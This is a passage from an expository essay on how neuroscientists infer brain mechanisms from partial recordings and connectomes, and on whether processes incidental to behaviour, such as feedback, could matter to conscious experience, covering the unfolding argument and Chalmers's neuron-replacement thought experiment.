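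Suppose neuron 1 excites neuron 2 directly, with a strength of 1. It also excites neuron 3, with a strength of 2, and neuron 3 inhibits neuron 2, with a strength of −1.5. If neuron 3 passes on half of what it receives, the total effect of neuron 1 on neuron 2 is

1 + (2 × 0.5 × −1.5) = −0.5

Someone who recorded only neurons 1 and 2 would see brief excitation followed by stronger inhibition, even though the connection between them is purely excitatory. They could not tell that neuron 3 was responsible. Brinkman and colleagues also describe two four-neuron circuits that differ in important ways but produce nearly identical measurements.

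Unrecorded neurons can also make a whole circuit seem to use a mechanism it doesn't. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, using two simulated networks that add up an input over time, as an animal might when accumulating evidence.

The first network was a *line attractor*, whose stable patterns of activity form a line. Activity pushed off the line returns to it, but can rest at any point along it. The network can therefore store a running total as a position on the line. To keep the activity from fading, the neurons must excite one another just enough to make up for what leaks away.

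The second network was a *feedforward chain*, which holds a memory by passing activity from one stage to the next. No stage sustains its own activity. If activity fades over a time τ at each stage, a chain with D stages can hold a memory for roughly D × τ.

Qian and colleagues recorded 5 per cent of the neurons in each network and fitted a model with five hidden variables to each recording. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well. They then calculated a "line attractor score", log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the times the model's slowest and second-slowest patterns take to fade. Earlier researchers had taken a score above 1 as a sign of an approximate line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so the slowest pattern in each lasted more than 64 times as long as the next. That result was correct for the line attractor network but wrong for the chain, which has no such long-lasting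 pattern.

### Why the chain looked like a line attractor

The error arises because the model has too few variables to form a long chain. Suppose the real chain has 100 stages and activity fades over 10 milliseconds at each, so the chain can hold information for about a second. A five-variable chain with the same fading time can hold it for only about 50 milliseconds. The model can therefore match the recordings only if one of its variables sustains itself. If a variable feeds a fraction λ of its activity back to itself, that activity fades over 10/(1 − λ) milliseconds, so λ = 0.99 gives the required second. The fitting procedure will therefore find a slow, self-sustaining pattern whether or not the network contains one.

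Qian and colleagues solved a simpler case exactly, in which random noise drives a chain of neurons and the investigator records only those at the end. The first recorded neuron receives its input from an unrecorded neighbour. In a very long chain, the two neurons' activity is so similar that the model attributes this input to the recorded neuron itself. As the chain gets longer, the fraction of its activity that this neuron appears to feed back to itself approaches 1. The result assumes unlimited recording time, so recording the same neurons for longer would not correct the mistake.

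The method recovered real line attractors even from 5 per cent of the neurons, so in these tests failing to find one would have been good evidence that none existed. Finding one was only weak evidence about which network had produced the data. Knowing which network it was matters for deciding which processes are needed, because a line attractor needs feedback between its neurons to store the total and a chain doesn't.

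Qian and colleagues found similar errors in nonlinear networks, where four fitting methods produced false *limit cycles* (self-sustaining rhythms). Adding hidden units to the model to represent the unrecorded neurons did not solve the problem. One of the four methods, CORNN, had done well in an earlier test (*CORNN*, 2023), in which a fitted model correctly predicted how a partly recorded network would respond to a distracting input that was not in the training data. That network did contain an attractor, so the two results are compatible.

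Neuroscientists have used fitted models to propose that real brains contain line attractors, including one in the hypothalamus that represents an aggressive state. Qian and colleagues argue that the best way to test these proposals is to disturb the activity directly, though they don't show that the proposals are wrong. In a chain, a push near the end should disappear quickly, while one near the beginning should last until it has travelled the whole way. In a line attractor, a push along the line should last wherever the experimenter applies it. It is not yet clear how precisely an experimenter would have to aim the push to see the difference.

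### A simulated fish and a new stimulus

Recording every neuron doesn't guarantee finding the right mechanism either. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, used a simulated zebrafish larva that swims in response to moving stripes. The part of its nervous system they studied has 36 units, and they knew the activity of every unit and all the connections. They searched for models that could predict the units' activity, using a program in which a language model wrote and revised the code. They fitted the models to three patterns of stripe movement and kept a fourth for testing.

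They ran the search twice. In the second run, they specified which connections existed, but not their strengths or whether each was excitatory or inhibitory. The table gives the average error of the best model from each run, on a scale where activity ranges from 0 to 1.

| Best model | Error on familiar patterns | Error on the new pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Without the wiring | 0.00005 | 0.13995 |
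| With the wiring | 0.00001 | 0.00027 |

Without the wiring, the best model was almost perfect on familiar patterns, but its error was about 2,800 times as large on the new one. This model was unusually bad, but the median error on the new pattern among the 50 highest-scoring models from that run was 0.008, still almost 30 times the median for the models with the wiring.

The model that failed had largely missed the input that one group of neurons receives from an earlier stage, and relied on feedback connections within the group that the real circuit doesn't have. An investigator who used it to decide what the fish needs would have included that feedback and left out the real input. The best model built with the wiring recovered which connections were excitatory and which were inhibitory, and their relative strengths.

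Ranking models by prediction error may even lead investigators to reject the correct mechanism if they leave out an important input. When Lueckmann and colleagues removed the visual input from the true circuit, it predicted future activity less accurately than a simple average did. Without that input, the circuit's activity died away, while the moving stripes sustained activity in the simulated fish.

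The conditions were very favourable, with few units and complete recordings. The program also received hints about how the circuit was organised and what its inputs did, so the list of connections may not explain all of the improvement.

### The right hidden states with the wrong dynamics

Even a single neuron can be difficult. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fibre with three hidden variables, m, h and n, which describe how open the "gates" in its membrane are. Each variable x moves towards a target value x∞, at a speed that depends on the voltage V:

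x' = (x∞(V) − x) / τ(V)

Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, simulated this neuron and trained models on its current and voltage alone. They then fitted a translation from each trained model's hidden variables to the three gates. They tested separately whether the translated values were right and whether they changed in the right way. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

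When the experimenter controlled the voltage, the voltage and the models' hidden variables together predicted m with an R² above 0.99. The voltage alone predicted it with an R² of 0.976, so the hidden variables added little. At the same points, the average R² for how fast m was changing was only 0.11 to 0.30, depending on the number of hidden variables.

The test itself seems sound. Zang and colleagues applied it to the true equations, rewritten in two different sets of variables, and got R² values of 0.995 and 0.970 for the rate of change.

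This is partly because a small error in a fast variable implies a large error in its rate of change. If a model's value for a gate is wrong by 0.01 and τ is 5 milliseconds, the rate given by the equation will be wrong by 0.002 per millisecond. If τ is 0.1 milliseconds, the rate will be wrong by 0.1 per millisecond. The translation adds its own errors, which can cancel or add to these, so two models with almost the same score for the gates can have very different dynamics.

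Zang and colleagues also compared two versions of another type of model, only one of which received the experimenter's commands as input. Both recovered the gates with an R² of about 0.74. But when the experimenter controlled the voltage, the R² for the rates of change was 0.63 for the version with the commands and −0.12 for the other, worse than guessing the average. Decoding the right variable from a model therefore doesn't show that the model uses it as the neuron does, just as decoding a stimulus from a brain area doesn't show that the animal uses the signal. The researchers limit their conclusions to the models and translations they tested.

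### How far a wiring diagram narrows the candidates

The zebrafish result is encouraging because neuroscientists can now measure the wiring of some real circuits. But a connectome leaves out properties such as how strongly each neuron responds to its input. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) develop a theory of what can be inferred without these properties. They train one network to imitate another that has the same connections but different cell properties. According to a summary of Beiran's talk about the work on the scientific seminar website World Wide (2024), the connections alone are often not enough to determine the activity of a network that performs a particular task, but adding recordings from a small subset of the neurons can be enough.

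A chain of two neurons shows why a recording can help so much. Suppose an investigator knows that the input drives neuron 1, which drives neuron 2, and that both connections have a strength of 1. The output is six times the input if neuron 1 doubles its input and neuron 2 triples what it receives, but also if neuron 1 triples and neuron 2 doubles. Recording neuron 1 once is enough to tell these cases apart, but recording neuron 2 adds nothing, because its activity is the output. The theory can help investigators choose which neurons to record.

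A nearly complete connectome should also help with the error that Qian and colleagues found. Their extra hidden units could connect in any way that fitted the data, whereas a model based on a connectome would include the unrecorded stages of the chain in their proper places. It could then explain a long memory without a spurious self-sustaining variable.

Evidence from real animals supports the same conclusion. Lappalainen and colleagues built a successful model of fly vision using measured wiring, and found that this approach is more likely to work when each neuron connects to relatively few others, as neurons in brains do. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2025) studied mice in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*. They found that some biological constraints, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, improved a model's predictions of what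 happens when experimenters disturb neural activity with light. This is a stricter test than predicting more of the same recording, because a model that has only learned which signals occur together is likely to fail it.

But a model with the right wiring doesn't by itself identify the processes a task needs. Jonas and Kording had a perfect wiring diagram of a chip and knew exactly what each transistor did, so they could simulate the chip perfectly, but this didn't explain how it worked. Someone with an equally good model of a brain could silence its neurons in any combination, as researchers did with the fly's walking circuit, but would still have to choose a task and a tolerance. Wiring also leaves out signals such as the worm's neuropeptides, and someone using a model restricted to the wiring could wrongly attribute their effects to the wired connections.

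## Whether a process incidental to behaviour could matter to experience

All the methods discussed so far judge a brain process by its effect on performance. A copy of a brain could pass every such test and still lack something that affects what the person experiences. "Experience" here means what it is like to see red or feel pain, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness.

A process can affect behaviour without producing any experience. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the primary visual cortex or its connections, say they see nothing in part of the scene but can often guess correctly what is there. *Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision* (de Graaf and Sack, 2014) describes a patient who consciously saw motion on only one side, although the human counterpart of area MT responded almost equally to motion on both sides.

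People experience much that their current task doesn't require. Someone counting red cars may notice that the sky is blue. The processes behind that experience are incidental to the counting, but they would be relevant to naming the colour of the sky. A harder case is a process that is incidental to every task, including describing one's own experience. If such a process mattered to experience, nothing the person said or did would reveal it.

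### Prerequisites, substrates and consequences

Researchers usually look for the brain activity behind an experience by comparing trials on which a person sees something with trials on which the person doesn't, while keeping the stimulus as similar as possible. In separate 2012 reviews, Aru and colleagues and the team of de Graaf, Hsieh and Sack pointed out that the activity that differs between these trials can have three roles.

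A *substrate* is the activity that directly gives rise to the experience, or that is the experience. A *prerequisite* is activity normally needed for the substrate to arise. If the substrate arose in some other way, perhaps in a dream, the experience would be the same without the prerequisite. Some researchers think activity in the primary visual cortex is a prerequisite for visual experience. A *consequence* is activity that follows the experience but could be absent without changing it. In de Graaf and Sack's example, pictures of beaches always remind someone of a long-lost friend, so the activity behind those memories occurs whenever the person sees one.

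These roles don't match the division between task-relevant and incidental processes. For instance, storing an experience in memory is a consequence of the experience, but a memory task needs that storage.

In the toy circuit, suppose the input is a flash of light and the output is the person saying "I saw it". If the relay's activity is the substrate of seeing the flash, the monitor's activity is at most a consequence. But if the monitor's activity is the substrate, silencing the monitor would end the experience while the person went on saying "I saw it". Recording, silencing and driving would give the same results in both cases.

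### Experiments without reports

In *binocular rivalry*, each eye sees a different image, and the person's experience switches between the two every few seconds. The images stay the same, so researchers can look for brain activity that changes with the experience. *Introspection, attention or awareness?* (Zaretskaya and Narinyan, 2014) explains that activity in the frontal and parietal lobes seems to increase at the switches whatever the images are. But people in these experiments usually pressed a button at each switch, so the activity might have come from deciding and responding.

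Frässle and colleagues (2014) tracked rivalry without requiring people to press a button. They showed one eye stripes moving left and the other eye stripes moving right. A person's eyes slowly follow the motion they are experiencing and then jerk back. After confirming that these movements matched what people reported, the researchers used them to detect switches in people who were only watching. To isolate activity specific to rivalry, they subtracted the activity during a replay, in which the image really changed. According to *The exclusionary approach to consciousness*, nearly all the frontal activity specific to rivalry disappeared when people did not have to report what they saw.

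This is good evidence that much of the frontal activity came from the reporting task. It is weaker evidence about experience, because people had similar experiences during rivalry and replay. Subtracting activity in one condition from activity in the other would remove any frontal activity the experiences shared.

The philosopher Ned Block, in *What is wrong with the no-report paradigm and how to fix it*, raises a different problem, that people who don't have to report what they see can still think about it. Researchers had used electrodes in monkeys' prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to decode which image the monkeys were seeing. The monkeys had no task except to keep their eyes still. Block replies that the electrodes could be picking up the monkeys' thoughts, since a bored monkey watching stripes go up and down for hours may think about "up" when it sees them go up and "down"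 when it sees them go down.

Block suggests making the switches too inconspicuous to think about, since nobody can stop a monkey or a person from thinking. Brascamp and colleagues had done this in 2015. They showed each eye a different pattern of moving dots that changed direction every 300 milliseconds. People easily noticed a switch between the eyes when the two patterns had different colours, but when the colours were the same, they could not tell a switch from the constant changes of direction. Scans showed frontal activity linked to switches when the colours differed but not when they matched. Separate tests, including one in which people judged how densely packed the dots were, indicated that rivalry still occurred when the colours matched.

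Phillips and Morales object in *The Fundamental Problem with No-Cognition Paradigms* that everyone should expect this result. The scans compared periods with a switch to periods without one. About ten changes of direction occur in three seconds of watching, and a switch adds at most one more that looks just like the others. Even if the prefrontal cortex were essential to experiencing every change, a scanner might not detect the difference between ten changes and eleven. More generally, researchers can match people's thoughts in two conditions only by making the conditions look alike, and then both sides predict similar frontal activity.

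Block answered that the two patterns do look different, since every dot moves in a different direction, although people don't notice which pattern they are seeing. Electrode recordings might therefore show activity that distinguishes the patterns. They would be a better test than the scans, but not finding such activity in the prefrontal cortex would be convincing only if the electrodes could detect equally subtle differences elsewhere.

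### A test of two theories

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, run by the Cogitate Consortium. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, we experience information when the brain broadcasts it widely through a network that includes the prefrontal cortex. According to *integrated information theory* (IIT), experience depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, and its supporters expect the relevant network to be mainly at the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance which results would count against each theory, and neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

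The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. In some blocks they looked for a particular face and a particular object, and in others for a particular letter and a particular shape. Faces were therefore relevant to the task in some blocks and irrelevant in others, but the direction they were facing was never relevant.

Some of the clearest results come from recordings made with electrodes inside the skulls of 29 patients with epilepsy. Researchers trained decoders to tell faces from objects when these stimuli were irrelevant to the task, then tested the decoders on blocks in which the stimuli were relevant.

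| What the decoder predicted | Back of the cortex | Prefrontal cortex | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face or object | Over 95% | About 70% | 50% |
| Direction the face was turned | About 95% | Not above chance | 33% |

Participants could plainly see which way a face was turned, so the second row is a problem for the claim that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person experiences. Workspace theory also predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it disappeared. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern, although ten electrodes elsewhere did.

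IIT did better on the duration of activity, since some areas at the back of the cortex stayed active as long as the image was on the screen, though information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second even when the face stayed visible longer. The theory also predicted lasting synchronisation between areas at the back of the cortex, but the researchers found only brief synchronisation. That failure is less conclusive because only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas.

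When participants were looking for a letter, the direction of a face was irrelevant to the task, yet the back of the cortex represented it and they presumably experienced it. This is a plausible case of a process that is incidental to the task but matters to experience. But the evidence is indirect. Participants saw every image clearly, so the experiment did not compare seen images with unseen ones, and the activity may have been a prerequisite of the experience. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests of the two theories in monkeys and mice.

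### The unfolding argument

Participants in the Cogitate experiment could have said which way a face was turned if asked. Some theories imply that experience can also depend on processes that make no difference to anything a person could do or say. According to *recurrent processing theory*, for example, we consciously see something only when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. Under IIT, a system in which signals travel only one way scores zero for consciousness.

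Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, argue that no experiment could support such theories. For any network with feedback, there is a one-way, or *feedforward*, network that responds to inputs in the same way, as accurately as required. Suppose a circuit tracks whether the number of flashes so far is odd by feeding its last answer back into itself. An engineer could replace it with a row of copies, each handling one time step and passing its answer to the next. At 100 steps a second, the row would need 1,000 copies to run for ten seconds and about 250 billion for 80 years. Nobody will build a feedforward brain this way, but the argument requires only that one is possible in principle.

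The feedforward brain would describe its experiences just as the original does. Doerig and colleagues argue that investigators can't use its internal wiring to decide whether it is conscious, because they are still trying to find out how consciousness relates to the brain. So if supporters of recurrent processing theory accept that the feedforward brain is conscious, their theory is false. If they deny it, they are relying on the theory itself, because no experiment on inputs and outputs could show that they are right.

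The argument also works in reverse. Doerig and colleagues imagine inserting a device with a high IIT score into a feedforward network, then a second device that exactly undoes the first's effect on the signal. The pair doesn't affect the output, so it is incidental to every task the network performs. Yet according to IIT, the pair would make the network conscious, and with a suitable device the network could experience the smell of ham while reporting that it saw a cat.

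Supporters of IIT accept that systems can behave the same way but differ in experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) states that an unconscious system could perform any behaviour a conscious one can, and sums this up as "being is not doing".

*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) notes that recurrent processing theory can be interpreted as requiring a certain kind of algorithm instead of physical feedback. A feedforward network could then count as carrying out the algorithm. Supporters of the theory can also avoid the unfolding argument this way, because it affects only the version that requires physical feedback.

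### Whether behaviour is the only evidence

Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, reply that the argument rules out too many theories. If theories about wiring are unscientific because behaviour can't test them, then so are theories about algorithms, including workspace theory, because behaviour doesn't reveal a system's algorithm either. For example, a machine could find every answer in an enormous table instead of working it out. Doerig and colleagues had answered an earlier version of this objection by saying that a lookup table would also contain a workspace, if a workspace is defined by its function. Usher and colleagues find this puzzling because looking up an answer and broadcasting information seem to be different algorithms. If the two count as the same only because they lead to the same behaviour, the resulting view is close to behaviourism,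 which most philosophers and psychologists have abandoned.

They also deny that behaviour and reports are the only evidence about consciousness. Each of us knows from our own case that we are conscious, and we can reasonably infer that other people with similar brains are too. A feedforward brain would differ from ours in a way that might matter, since the cerebellum, whose wiring is largely feedforward, seems to have no particular role in human consciousness. Researchers could also use magnetic stimulation to disrupt feedback in their own brains and notice whether their experience changed, without assuming that any theory is true.

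Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, replied to critics who appealed to first-person experience. They argued that if experience has no effect on what we say, we can't trust reports of experience, including those that supporters of IIT use to justify the theory.

Usher and colleagues are right that experiments on people can support or undermine the claim that *human* consciousness requires feedback. If disrupting feedback never changed anyone's experience, that would count against the claim. But disrupting feedback also changes what the brain computes. To find out whether experience depends on the feedback itself or on the computation, a researcher would have to replace the feedback with something that performed the same computation without feedback. The person would then report no change, whichever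 answer was right. The unfolding argument therefore doesn't make theories that require feedback unscientific, but it does show that experiments on reports can't settle this question. Anyone copying a brain into different hardware would face the same question.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

David Chalmers has argued that we can work out by reasoning whether a process incidental to behaviour could matter to experience. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he defends the principle that any two systems with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough level of detail, have the same experiences. Functional organisation is how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of.

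Chalmers uses the thought experiment that Cao criticises, in which silicon chips replace a person's neurons one by one. If the person ends up with no experience, their experience must either vanish when a single chip goes in or fade gradually. A sudden loss would be strange, because all of the person's experience would have depended on one neuron. If it fades, at some stage the person will see only a faint red but sincerely say that it is as vivid as ever, because the chips send the rest of the brain the same signals the neurons did. Chalmers finds it very implausible that someone who is thinking clearly could be so wrong about their own experience.

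A second version deals with the possibility that the chips produce a different experience instead of none. Suppose a person has a neural circuit and an equivalent silicon one, with a switch between them. If the neural circuit produces an experience of red and the silicon one an experience of blue, repeatedly flipping the switch would make the person's experience alternate between the two colours without the person noticing. Chalmers thinks this is very implausible too.

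The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel objects that the argument won't persuade the people it is meant for, as McLean explains in *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*. Someone who doubts that a silicon person's reports are evidence of experience has no reason to trust the reports of someone who is half silicon. This objection weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because early in the replacement nearly all of the person's brain is still biological, including the parts that make judgements about experience. A sceptic has to explain why those judgements would be wrong. Mogensen offers an explanation in *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, but it assumes that conscious brain activity has a holistic structure, which Mogensen considers the proposal's greatest weakness.

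If the argument works, it may support more than Chalmers's principle. Doerig and colleagues imagine replacing the parts of the brain that process sound with a feedforward implant that sends out the same signals. The implant would be organised differently inside, so the principle doesn't apply to it. But the person would still sincerely say that music sounds the same, and it would be just as odd for them to be wrong.

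### What a replacement neuron would have to do

Cao's reply in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* is compatible with Chalmers's principle. Cao doubts that anything very different from a brain could have the same functional organisation. If nothing could, the principle would be true but would not help anyone make a conscious copy of a brain out of silicon.

A replacement for a neuron would have to reproduce much more than its spikes. Cao notes that the relevant unit may sometimes be smaller than a neuron, because a single branch can produce its own local spikes and release neurotransmitter without affecting the cell body. The replacement would also have to work at the right speed, but simulating the interaction of just two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing. McLean adds that it would need detectors all over its surface for every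 neurotransmitter, and a supply of chemicals for making new ones. Perhaps only another neuron could meet all these requirements.

This objection is strong against the surgery but weaker against copying a whole brain at once. A chip needs real neurotransmitters only because its neighbours are still biological. In a complete simulation, simulated cells can pass numbers to each other instead. Replacing a large region at a time would also leave fewer places where silicon has to exchange chemicals with living tissue. However, Chalmers's argument becomes less persuasive as the pieces get larger, because it would be less strange for experience to vanish in one step.

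Cao's point about detail still applies to a simulation. If a neuron's chemistry affects how the neuron will respond next, that chemistry is part of the functional organisation, and Chalmers's principle doesn't apply to a copy that leaves it out. How much chemistry the copy must include depends on how finely one has to describe the organisation, and the replacement argument doesn't settle that.

### What a copy of a brain may leave out

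Someone who wants a copy only for the work it can do may leave out any process incidental to that work, but anyone who wants the copy to have the original person's experiences also has to decide what experience depends on.

| What experience depends on | What the copy must preserve | Whether software could be enough |
|---|---|---|
| A particular function, such as broadcasting information | That function and the information it uses | Yes |
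| Detailed functional organisation | How the parts affect one another, possibly including some chemistry | Yes, if running the software reproduces that organisation |
| Physical causal structure, as in IIT | How the physical parts of the hardware affect one another | Only on hardware with the right structure |

The last row doesn't rule out consciousness in silicon. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that a chip could in principle have the same causal structure as a network of neurons, and that IIT would then attribute the same consciousness to both. But if IIT is true, adding biological detail to a simulation won't make up for running it on hardware that lacks that structure.

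Asking the copy whether it is conscious would not help to choose between the rows, because a copy that behaves like the original will say yes in every case. Experiments on people before the copying can provide some evidence. If changing a process changes what people say they experience, a cautious copier should keep that process, even if it is incidental to the tasks the copy will perform. If changing the process never affects any report, the copier can conclude that it doesn't matter to experience only by assuming that any change in experience would change what a person could say.
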